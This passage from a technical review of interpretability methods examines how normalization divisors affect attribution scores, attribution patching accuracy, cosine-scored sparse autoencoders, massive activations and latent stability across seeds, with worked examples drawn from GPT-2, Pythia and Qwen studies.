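This local model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt, but it may respond differently from the original to changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation. When they perturbed features in the original model, the local model's predictions were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later. These errors have several possible causes, including the transcoder itself, so they do not measure the error from constant divisors alone.

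### Effects that act through the divisor

The full gradient score of a component c splits into two parts. For f = w·x/‖x‖,

c·∇f = w·c/‖x‖ − f (c·x)/‖x‖²

The first term is the score with a constant divisor. The second is the component's effect on the divisor, which is proportional to the component's share of the squared length, (c·x)/‖x‖². These shares add up to 1, so the second terms together subtract f from the total. In the example, the shares are 9/25 and 16/25, and the full scores are 0.6 − 0.216 = 0.384 and 0 − 0.384 = −0.384.

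Holding the normalization divisor constant removes the second term. This restores completeness, but it also assigns zero to a component that acts only by increasing the norm of the residual stream, as an ideal entropy neuron would. Researchers can avoid this tradeoff by reporting the two terms separately, which requires no extra passes through the model.

To measure how much the deleted effect matters, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared each GPT-2 Small attention head's direct logit attribution for the correct next token with its true direct effect, over 1,000 sequences. It computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalization. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

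An error of this size is a reason not to rely on small differences between heads in direct logit attribution. However, the size depends partly on measuring a single logit. The divisor's term is proportional to f, so adding a constant to every logit changes the error, even though it does not change the softmax output. It also does not change the difference between two logits, and the error for that difference could be larger or smaller.

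### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The same paper removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, so that the divisor is actually constant. It replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed number, the average over many tokens, and kept the mean subtraction, gain and bias, which are all linear or constant. Removing every layer's normalization at once ruined the model, so it was removed one layer at a time during fine-tuning on web text, first from the inputs to the MLPs, then from the inputs to attention, and finally from the final normalization. An extra loss term penalized differences in the stream's standard deviation across positions.

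The table shows the increase in loss relative to a control that kept LayerNorm and received the same number of fine-tuning steps.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Increase on web text | Increase on filtered Pile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

These increases in loss are small compared with total losses of 2.4 to 3.1, but longer fine-tuning did not remove them. The filtering excludes sequences with tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in the fine-tuning text. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.5 for the control, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss was close to the original model's. The overconfidence probably arises because a fixed divisor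 does not limit the logits when an unusual input produces a very long activation.

In the converted GPT-2 Small, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to exactly zero. It must be zero because the final step is now linear. In the control fine-tuned with LayerNorm, the error was 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

The exact attributions describe the converted model, which may work somewhat differently from the original. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the norm of the first token's activation normally rises to about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. A finding about the converted model must therefore also be checked in the original.

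### The accuracy of attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching without running the patched model. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output:

estimated effect = (h_patch − h) · ∇f(h)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with true patching effects for connections between components and found an R² of 0.27, with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects.

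Normalization is a likely source of error in the estimate, because f curves as the activation's direction changes. The table shows two versions of the estimate for f = x₁/‖x‖, starting from (3, 4).

| Patched activation | True change in f | Ordinary gradient | Divisor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.768 | −1.2 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0 |

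A constant divisor makes the estimate exact if the patch preserves the activation's length, as in the first two rows. If the length changes, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the third row, the estimate violates the invariance requirement because it predicts an effect from doubling the activation, even though the activation's length has no effect on the output. Constant divisors are safest when the two prompts give activations of similar length at the patched position, which is easy to check.

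In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used constant divisors in attribution patching, along with other LRP rules. They also held attention weights constant and treated the activation function in each MLP neuron as multiplication by a constant. They compared the estimates with true patching on 100 prompt pairs from the two-name task that Makelov and colleagues used. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was also large in the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs.

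Because several rules changed together, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from normalization. Jafari and colleagues cite the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who attributed the failures in the residual stream mainly to large activations and LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested his explanation directly, using GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. It compared attribution patching with true patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts for the same task. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

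The remaining nonlinear steps, in attention and the MLPs, must therefore cause large errors by themselves, at least in this model and task. RelP treats those steps as linear too, which probably accounts for much of its gain. Applying RelP's rules one at a time would show whether it does.

More recent circuit studies combine constant divisors with a second method. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to find candidate neurons in Pythia models, then used integrated gradients to check that the linear approximations had not biased the ranking. The paper describes holding both LayerNorm's centring and its scaling constant. If this means treating the subtracted mean as a constant, a component that raises every coordinate equally could wrongly receive a nonzero score, even though LayerNorm removes that increase.

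The choice of method also affects the resulting circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared RelP with a patching method based on integrated gradients. Both methods supported its main conclusion that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily between tasks, while circuits made of neurons do not. However, the two methods produced circuits with different members, distributed differently across layers.

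### McCann's comparison with integrated gradients

McCann reports the worst failure of attribution patching. In one Pythia-70m model, McCann replaced the output of each of the six layers with its mean and measured the change in loss on eight sequences of 128 tokens. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients with 32 steps. In five small models trained on bracket sequences, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 for attribution patching and was above 0.9995 in every model for integrated gradients.

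The comparison is much less informative than it appears from these numbers. It covers only six layers, and a correlation of 0.05 from six points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The success of integrated gradients is also nearly guaranteed. The path runs between the layer's mean output and its actual output, so by completeness the scores add up to exactly the change in loss that the experiment measures. McCann acknowledges this and describes the agreement as a check on the numerical integration. A researcher who wants only the total effect of replacing a layer's output can get it from a single forward pass, without 32 gradient computations.

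The failure of attribution patching is more convincing, because its predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. McCann attributes this to small, noisy gradients near the end of training, but there is a more specific reason in this case. A change to the layer's own output weights and bias could also move its output slightly towards its mean. If training has found a minimum of the loss, such a small change has no first-order effect on the average loss, so attribution patching should predict almost no effect. This argument does not apply to the difference between two logits on chosen prompts, because training does not minimize that difference. McCann's result is a good reason not to use attribution patching to predict the effect of mean ablation on average loss, but it has little bearing on how accurate the method is in circuit studies.

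### Which methods satisfy implementation invariance

To show that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for equivalent networks, and so violate Implementation Invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compare

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g are equal for every input, because their inner expressions match when x₁ is at least 1 and both outputs are zero otherwise. At (3, 1), both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both functions. DeepLIFT gives the same values for f but 2 and −1 for g, because it computes a separate finite difference at each ReLU and the inner ReLUs receive different inputs.

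Any method that depends only on the function's values and gradients satisfies Implementation Invariance. This includes gradient times input, integrated gradients and every other method that integrates gradients along a fixed path. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Eric Friedman's theorem that these path methods are the only ones that always satisfy Implementation Invariance, completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) together.

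Holding a divisor constant violates the axiom, because the result depends on where the division appears in the formula. For example, |x₁|/‖x‖ equals √(1 − x₂²/‖x‖²) for every nonzero vector. At (3, 4), holding ‖x‖ at 5 gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.6 and 0 with the first formula, but 0 and −1.07 with the second.

| Method | Same result for every network that computes the function? | Sum of scores if the function ignores length |
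|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Yes | Zero |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, with a fixed baseline | Change in output from the baseline |
| Removing one feature at a time | Yes | Generally neither zero nor the output |
| Gradient times input with a constant divisor | No | The output, for a linear readout without biases |
| DeepLIFT | No | Change in output from the baseline |

This violation matters less in practice than the table suggests. When researchers compare transformers that compute the same function, the models usually differ by rotated residual streams, folded gains or rescaled weights rather than by arbitrary changes of formula. Direct logit attribution gives a sublayer the same score before and after each of these changes, because any change in the sublayer's output cancels against a matching change in the divisor or the unembedding. Scores for individual residual stream coordinates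 still depend on the choice of axes, as the relabelled models showed, so scores for whole sublayers are safer to compare between models.

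## Sparse autoencoders that spend their dictionary on vector length

The standard SAE score grows with an activation's length, so a latent can fire on a long activation that matches its direction poorly. Length can also determine which latents stay active when an SAE limits how many can be active at once.

### How length beats alignment

If w is a latent's encoder direction and we leave out the biases, the latent's score is

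w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x)

Many recent SAEs enforce sparsity by limiting how many latents can be active instead of by adding a penalty. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the kN highest scores in a batch of N tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

Suppose a batch contains a short activation, (3, 4), and a long one, (16, 12), and the budget allows two active latents in total. Latent A has direction (0.6, 0.8) and latent B has direction (1, 0). The table shows the score ‖x‖ᵃ cos(w, x) for four values of the exponent a. The score is the inner product when a = 1 and the cosine when a = 0.

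| Activation and latent | a = 1 | a = 0.26 | a = 0.08 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, A | 5.0 | 1.52 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Short, B | 3.0 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Long, A | 19.2 | 2.09 | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| Long, B | 16.0 | 1.74 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

Scoring by inner product gives both places to the long activation, although the short one matches latent A perfectly, while scoring by cosine gives one place to each. A separate budget for each token would also prevent this competition, because length multiplies all of a token's scores by the same factor and so does not change their order.

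### A learned exponent for length

Naihin and Stambler let training choose the exponent. Their score is

s = eᵇ ‖x_c‖ᵃ cos(x_c, w) + b_enc

where x_c is the activation minus the decoder's bias, b sets the overall scale and b_enc is the latent's own bias. One version learns a single exponent for the whole dictionary. Another gives each latent its own exponent, made up of a shared base and an individual offset.

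Fixing the exponent at 0 would remove length from the score more completely, but the decoder would still have to reconstruct the activation at full length. In an early test at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, where the typical norm is about 407, an autoencoder with plain cosine scores, which are at most 1, explained only 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents never fired. A third version also scores with plain cosines but avoids this problem by rescaling the finished reconstruction to the input's length.

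The main experiment used 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 80 active per token. For each of eight classification tasks, Naihin and Stambler found the single latent that best predicted the label, then averaged the accuracies. The table gives means over three training seeds.

| Score | Variance explained | Single-latent accuracy | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
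| Inner product | 0.770 | 0.667 | 1 (fixed) |
| Cosine with a shared exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.258 |
| Cosine with an exponent per latent | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.076 on average |

The gap is large compared with the standard deviation across seeds, which was at most 0.013. No latent's exponent exceeded 0.5, and Naihin and Stambler conclude that training favors direction over length. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because every exponent started at 0. At layer 27 the average was still rising, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.36 after 500 million.

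The gain was smaller in other models. It was 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and averaged between 5 and 12 points in three sizes of Qwen3 with a shorter training run.

### Latents that fire on long activations

To compare the two dictionaries, Naihin and Stambler matched latents that fired on the same tokens (a correlation of at least 0.7) and had similar decoder directions (a cosine above 0.7). They matched 8,661 of the standard SAE's latents and left 55,789 unmatched. The quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors accounted for 86% of the firing of these unmatched latents, compared with 57% for the cosine SAE's unmatched latents.

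With only the matched latents, the accuracy gap between the two SAEs shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Adding back the standard SAE's unmatched latents did not improve the accuracy of a classifier that could use five latents, but adding back the cosine SAE's unmatched latents raised it by 7.8 points.

The count of 55,789 probably overstates the number of latents that detect only length. Later experiments in this section show that two standard SAEs that differ only in their random seed also fail to match on a large share of their latents, and the paper does not include this baseline. A latent for a real concept would also fire more often on long activations if its score grew with length, so frequent firing on them does not prove that a latent detects only length.

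The reconstruction figures for long activations also seem to conflict with the reported variance explained. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. If that ratio were typical, the errors on those tokens alone would be many times the total variance, yet the SAE reportedly explains 77% of it. The paper points out that the variance within this quarter is small, but this does not resolve the conflict. The two figures probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging.

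### Gradient reweighting and swapped scores

Length could also cause the problem through the gradient. The derivative of w · x_c with respect to w is x_c, so long activations change the encoder weights more during training. Naihin and Stambler tested this by dividing each token's reconstruction loss by the token's norm or squared norm. In a run of 50 million tokens, accuracy rose only from 0.530 to 0.532 and 0.536, respectively, while the cosine SAE reached 0.648. Unequal gradients therefore explain little of the gap.

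They also trained one SAE with each score, then computed both scores from each set of weights without further training.

| Trained with | Scored with | Variance explained | Single-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on the score used at test time. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the standard SAE never learns the missing concepts. With length mostly removed from their scores, the standard SAE's existing latents detect the concepts nearly as well as the cosine SAE's do. However, the swapped version reconstructs activations less accurately, so it is not a good replacement.

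The cosine score also helped when each token had a separate budget, raising accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802, even though an activation's length cannot affect the ranking in that setting. Naihin and Stambler attribute the remaining advantage to differences in the lengths of the encoder directions. But when they set all those lengths to 1 and kept the inner product, accuracy fell to 0.645. A simpler explanation is that the classifier uses each latent's numerical value, which still grows with the activation's length.

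The paper gives accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different places for what appears to be the same standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable. The cosine score was better each time, but the margin varied from 7 to 12 points.

### Sentiment, LayerNorm and automated descriptions

Sentiment is the only task where the standard score beats the version with an exponent per latent. The table shows five of the eight tasks for one training seed.

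| Task | Inner product | Shared exponent | Exponent per latent | Plain cosine, length restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Programming languages | 0.515 | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.784 |
| News topics | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.720 |
| Product categories | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.675 |
| Sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 | 0.795 |

Naihin and Stambler suggest that length carries information about sentiment. The last row partly supports this, since accuracy is lowest when the score ignores length completely. But the shared exponent of 0.258 is slightly more accurate than the inner product, so at most a weak dependence on length is useful. Aparin and Gaintseva's length-only probe for sentiment reached just 53.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, although on different data.

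The second exception is the deep layers of LayerNorm models. Naihin and Stambler removed a latent's direction from activations and tested whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted the effect on the output. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was the better predictor for all latents at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the cosine was better for 44% of latents at layer 9 and 78% at layer 27.

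The paper's explanation relies on the mean of the stream, which LayerNorm removes. LayerNorm also removes scale as completely as RMSNorm does, so the exception remains unexplained. The exception may partly reflect the test. Among Qwen3-8B tokens of similar length, the cosine was the better predictor for only 40% to 70% of latents. The SAEs for Pythia and Falcon were also trained on only 5 million tokens.

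Automated interpretability scores show no advantage for the cosine. To produce these scores, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it, and the description succeeds if it predicts when the latent fires on new text. The success rate was 20.1% for the standard SAE, 21.3% with a shared exponent and 19.2% with an exponent per latent. If most standard latents detected only length, they would probably be harder to describe in terms of content. The paper acknowledges that these latents may represent something its eight tasks do not cover.

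### Centring and gain

Even with an exponent of 0, this score is not exactly invariant to the activation's length, because it subtracts the decoder bias first. Suppose the bias is (2, 0) and the latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) becomes (1, 4) after subtraction, which has a cosine of 0.92 with the latent. Doubling the original activation to (6, 8) gives (4, 8) after subtraction, and the cosine rises to 0.98. RMSNorm would map (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector.

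There is still a good reason to centre the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a latent's score into w · μ + w · (x − μ), where μ is the average activation. Centring removes the first term, which is the same for every input. If μ is long compared with the typical deviation from it, this constant dominates the score, and a newly initialized latent fires on nearly every input or on none.

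An SAE would achieve both aims if it first divided each activation by its length and then subtracted the average of the normalized activations. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) would then give identical scores.

The cosine score also omits the gain. An RMSNorm layer with gain (2, 1) scales the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8), which points in a different direction. Naihin and Stambler propose multiplying the activation by the gain before computing the cosine. That could match a particular sublayer more closely, but many later sublayers read the residual stream, each with its own gain, so no single choice matches all of them.

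### A direction with most of the variance

The longest activations in a transformer often come from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Massive activations appear to be common in the layer that Naihin and Stambler studied. They report an average norm of 9,689 for activations where the standard SAE's unmatched latents fire, 48 times the average over sampled tokens. A few extremely long activations could therefore account for much of the apparent general preference for length.

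In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how these extreme values affect SAE training and evaluation. In the middle layers of ten language models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's component along this direction correlated above 0.999 with its norm, or length. Latents that reconstruct this direction therefore respond to length almost by definition.

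SAE researchers usually measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained. If PC1 holds a share p of the variance, then

total error = p × (error along PC1) + (1 − p) × (error elsewhere)

where each error is a fraction of the variance in its own part of the space. In Qwen-2.5-7B, p is 0.99888 and the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly. It leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but this contributes only 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total. The usual score is therefore 99.96% of variance explained.

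Delisle and Tan also trained each SAE several times with different random seeds. They ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction from another run.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Recurrence, all latents | Recurrence, 50 most important |
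|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. A researcher who picked latents by this measure of importance would mostly be studying latents that depend on the random seed.

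### Many ways to reconstruct one direction

Suppose PC1 is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and an activation is (100, 0, 0). An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly in any of the following ways.

| Active latents | Score of each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 100 | 100 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 83.3 | 166.7 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 83.3 | 166.7 |

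TopK limits the number of active latents but not their scores, so all three solutions are equally good if at least two latents can be active. Training with different seeds can produce different solutions. The cosines between directions in the second row and those in the third are only 0.36, too low for the directions to count as recurring. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions of this kind exist.

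The example also explains why these latents seem so important. Setting the first latent in the second row to zero leaves (50, −66.7, 0). The reconstruction loses half its length along PC1 and gains a large component along the second axis that the original activation lacked. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a latent's contribution that lies outside PC1 reproduced 97% of the damage in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the measured importance therefore comes from disrupting a cancellation between latents.

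A gentler test replaces each latent's positive scores with other positive scores of the same latent. How much of the instability remains under this test depends on the model. In GPT-2, 83% of the 50 most important latents recurred, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

### Penalizing large scores

Given the sums in the table, one remedy could be to add a penalty of β times the sum of the scores to the training loss. The penalty is 100β for a single latent along PC1 and 166.7β for each pair, so it favours the single latent, which can be reproduced across seeds.

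With β = 0.3, recurrence among the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. SAEs that rely only on this kind of penalty for sparsity, without a TopK budget, had recurrence rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested.

With the penalty, the number of GPT-2 latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to 1,307, whereas the simple example suggests it should fall towards zero. Their recurrence rate also rose, from 3% to 72%. The SAE still divides PC1 among many latents, but the penalty makes different seeds divide it in similar ways. The penalty can also be too strong. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with different training settings, the same β left an average of only 0.05 latents active per token, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

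### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call bypass, is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. If v is a unit vector along PC1 and μ is the average activation, the SAE receives

x − μ − (v · (x − μ)) v

and the final reconstruction is the SAE's output plus μ and the removed component. Because bypass removes a direction and not a coordinate, it works equally well in a rotated residual stream.

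Bypass raised recurrence among the 50 most important latents to 73% in GPT-2, 94.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, it also reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% and cut the loss added when the SAE's reconstruction is substituted by 44%. Reconstruction improved by at most 5% in the other models. Bypass probably helps because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 when it reconstructs a massive activation, and bypass frees them for everything else.

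Bypass stores one extra number per token, the component along PC1. To test whether this extra number was the source of the gain, Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE's budget from 64 latents to 63. Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement, and three other models kept 68% to 80%.

For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining latents recur. Excluding these latents from the ranking does not improve the reconstruction.

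Bypass does not help with every use of an SAE. It changed the average accuracy of classifiers with 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model. It made the most important latents easier to describe automatically in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. After bypass, copying the scores of five top-ranked latents from another sentence switched Pythia-1.4B's preferred verb in 37.5% of cases on a subject–verb agreement task, up from 0%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate rose only from 0% to 2%.

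### The model uses massive activations

Discarding PC1 as noise would be a mistake, because massive activations support attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. Normalization turns an activation with one enormous coordinate into nearly the same vector every time, which gives attention heads a stable target. Delisle and Tan tested how much the model depends on PC1 by replacing the component along PC1 with an average and measuring the loss.

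| Intervention | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 2.60 | 2.58 |
| Overall average | 4.73 | 4.61 | 8.44 |
| Average at the same token position | 3.93 | 2.60 | 4.44 |
| Removing a random direction instead | 3.94 | 2.60 | 2.59 |

The first replacement does severe damage, so the component matters a great deal to these models. In GPT-2 and Llama, however, the average for the token's position works as well as the true value, so the component carries almost no information about the text.

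Requiring an SAE to ignore inert properties would therefore not exclude PC1. The distortion arises because the reconstruction loss weights each direction by its variance, and PC1 has disproportionately high variance for the information it carries. Bypassing PC1 preserves it for the model but removes it from the measurement.

The severity of the problem depends on which tokens a researcher includes. The massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama occur mainly at the first position, and excluding that position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan used texts of at most 128 tokens, which makes first positions unusually common. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, they found PC1's share was 88% with texts of that length but 33% with texts of 2,049 tokens.

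### Instability without massive activations

Massive activations do not explain all of the variation between seeds. After they were bypassed, between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred, about the same as before. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the initialization. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With much longer training, up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

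Unstable latents don't match one to one between runs, but they still span similar subspaces. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80 but reproduced individual directions in the plane only about a quarter of the time. As with PC1, the data determine the subspace better than they determine the individual latents that span it.

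Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable latents and found that the stable ones had a much larger effect on the loss, even with four times as many unstable latents removed to compensate for their lower activity. This seems to contradict the result for the 50 most important latents. But Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence over the whole dictionary. The relationship reverses only at the top of the importance ranking, among the latents that reconstruct PC1, which make up about 1% of the dictionary. Removing many of these latents together may also do less damage than removing them one at a time, since no cancellation is left to disrupt.

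Recurrence can reveal problems that automated descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the descriptions of some latents still scored high, but the share of stable latents collapsed. Equal description scores are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

### Preprocessing the activations

Many researchers rescale activations before training an SAE, but some forms of rescaling preserve relative lengths. *ReSAE* (2026) divides all activations at a given depth by one constant, their root-mean-square size. This makes activations at different depths comparable in size, but an activation twice as long as another at the same depth remains twice as long.

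Unit-norm preprocessing divides each activation by its own length. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) subtracts a learned bias and then the mean of the activation's entries, and then divides by the length. The last two steps resemble LayerNorm, but subtracting the bias first makes the result depend slightly on the original length, as it does in the cosine score.

Per-token normalization also limits the influence of massive activations. If 1% of tokens have massive activations, they hold only 1% of the total squared length once every vector is scaled to length 1. Whitening equalizes the variances of the principal components, so PC1 no longer dominates the loss. Norm filtering excludes very long activations from training.

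Delisle and Tan compared these methods using the same training settings. They undid any preprocessing before measuring the error outside PC1 and the language model's loss with the SAE's reconstruction substituted in. The table shows the version of bypass with 63 latents.

| Method | GPT-2 error | GPT-2 loss | Qwen-2.5-7B error | Qwen-2.5-7B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
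| Bypass | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Unit norm | 13.8% | 4.129 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mean subtraction and unit norm | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Norm filtering | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |

Bypass and whitening are about equally good for Qwen and make little difference for GPT-2. Whitening more than doubles Qwen's total error, because it gives PC1 much less weight, but the model's loss does not get worse.

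Unit-norm preprocessing comes closest to what the next sublayer receives, yet it performs worse than the standard method here. This is partly due to the measurement, because restoring the original lengths multiplies a small error on a massive activation by a very large number. But the loss also rises, so the measurement does not explain the whole gap. These experiments did not measure how well single latents detect concepts, which is where the cosine score had its advantage. Neither paper compares cosine scoring with bypass on the same SAEs.

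Norm filtering fails badly when the SAE has to reconstruct the activations that its training excluded. On ordinary tokens alone, it is about as good as the standard method for GPT-2 (13.4% error against 13.6%) but worse for Qwen (34.3% against 27.8%). Norm filtering is reasonable only if the researcher also leaves long activations unchanged when using the SAE.

Preprocessing also determines how far one can trust the scores of published SAEs. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which use mean subtraction and unit norm, the error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error in normalized units, but for one of them the ratio is 10.9 in the original units. The Qwen Scope SAEs for Qwen models were trained without extremely long activations, but the cutoff was not stated. With every token included, the ratio was between 92 and 220 at the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested. Excluding the 0.8%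 of tokens whose norms exceeded five times the median reduced it to about 1.03, so users of these SAEs should apply a similar filter.

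## Dictionaries built from what later layers use

Cosine scoring, bypass and whitening change how an SAE treats activations, but none of them uses the weights that later layers apply to those activations. More broadly, any dictionary fitted only to one layer's activations finds features of the activations, the patterns that summarize them most compactly. These may differ from the features of the model, the variables its later computations use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, that an SAE may describe its training text better than it describes the network.

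### Ten neurons that compute a square

Suppose an MLP layer receives a number x between −5 and 5 and approximates x² with ten neurons. Five of them compute ReLU(x − k) for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other five compute ReLU(−x − k) for the same values of k. The two neurons with k = 0 have an output weight of 1, and the other eight have an output weight of 2. When x is 3, the first five activations are (3, 2, 1, 0, 0), the other five are zero, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at whole numbers and at most 0.25 too high between them.

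The hidden activation has ten dimensions, but the output depends only on its component along the vector of output weights. If x is equally likely to take any value in its range, that direction accounts for 16% of the activations' variance, while the first principal component accounts for 72%. The first principal component separates positive from negative values of x, but it is exactly perpendicular to the output weights, so it has no effect on the output.

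An SAE trained to reconstruct these activations therefore reduces its error most by distinguishing 3 from −3, even though the layer's output does not distinguish them. Its latents would have clear labels, such as "x is large and positive", that correctly describe the input.

With only one output, the weights show immediately which direction matters, but a real MLP could run many such circuits on shared neurons. For example, 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function would have its own ten-dimensional subspace with one important direction, and the subspaces would overlap.

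The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong description. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary of colours and shapes needs two active latents per object, but a dictionary with one latent per combination, such as "red square", needs only one. The activations alone give no reason to prefer the first dictionary.

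One reply is that a "red square" latent is still informative, because adding its effect on later layers to that of the "red circle" latent recovers the effect of red. But the same argument applies equally well to individual neurons, since they represent the activation with no error and every feature is some combination of them. A dictionary is supposed to find the combinations that the model uses. The reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to detect red squares, but not for someone who wants to explain how the model computes its answer.

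### What SAEs find in random networks

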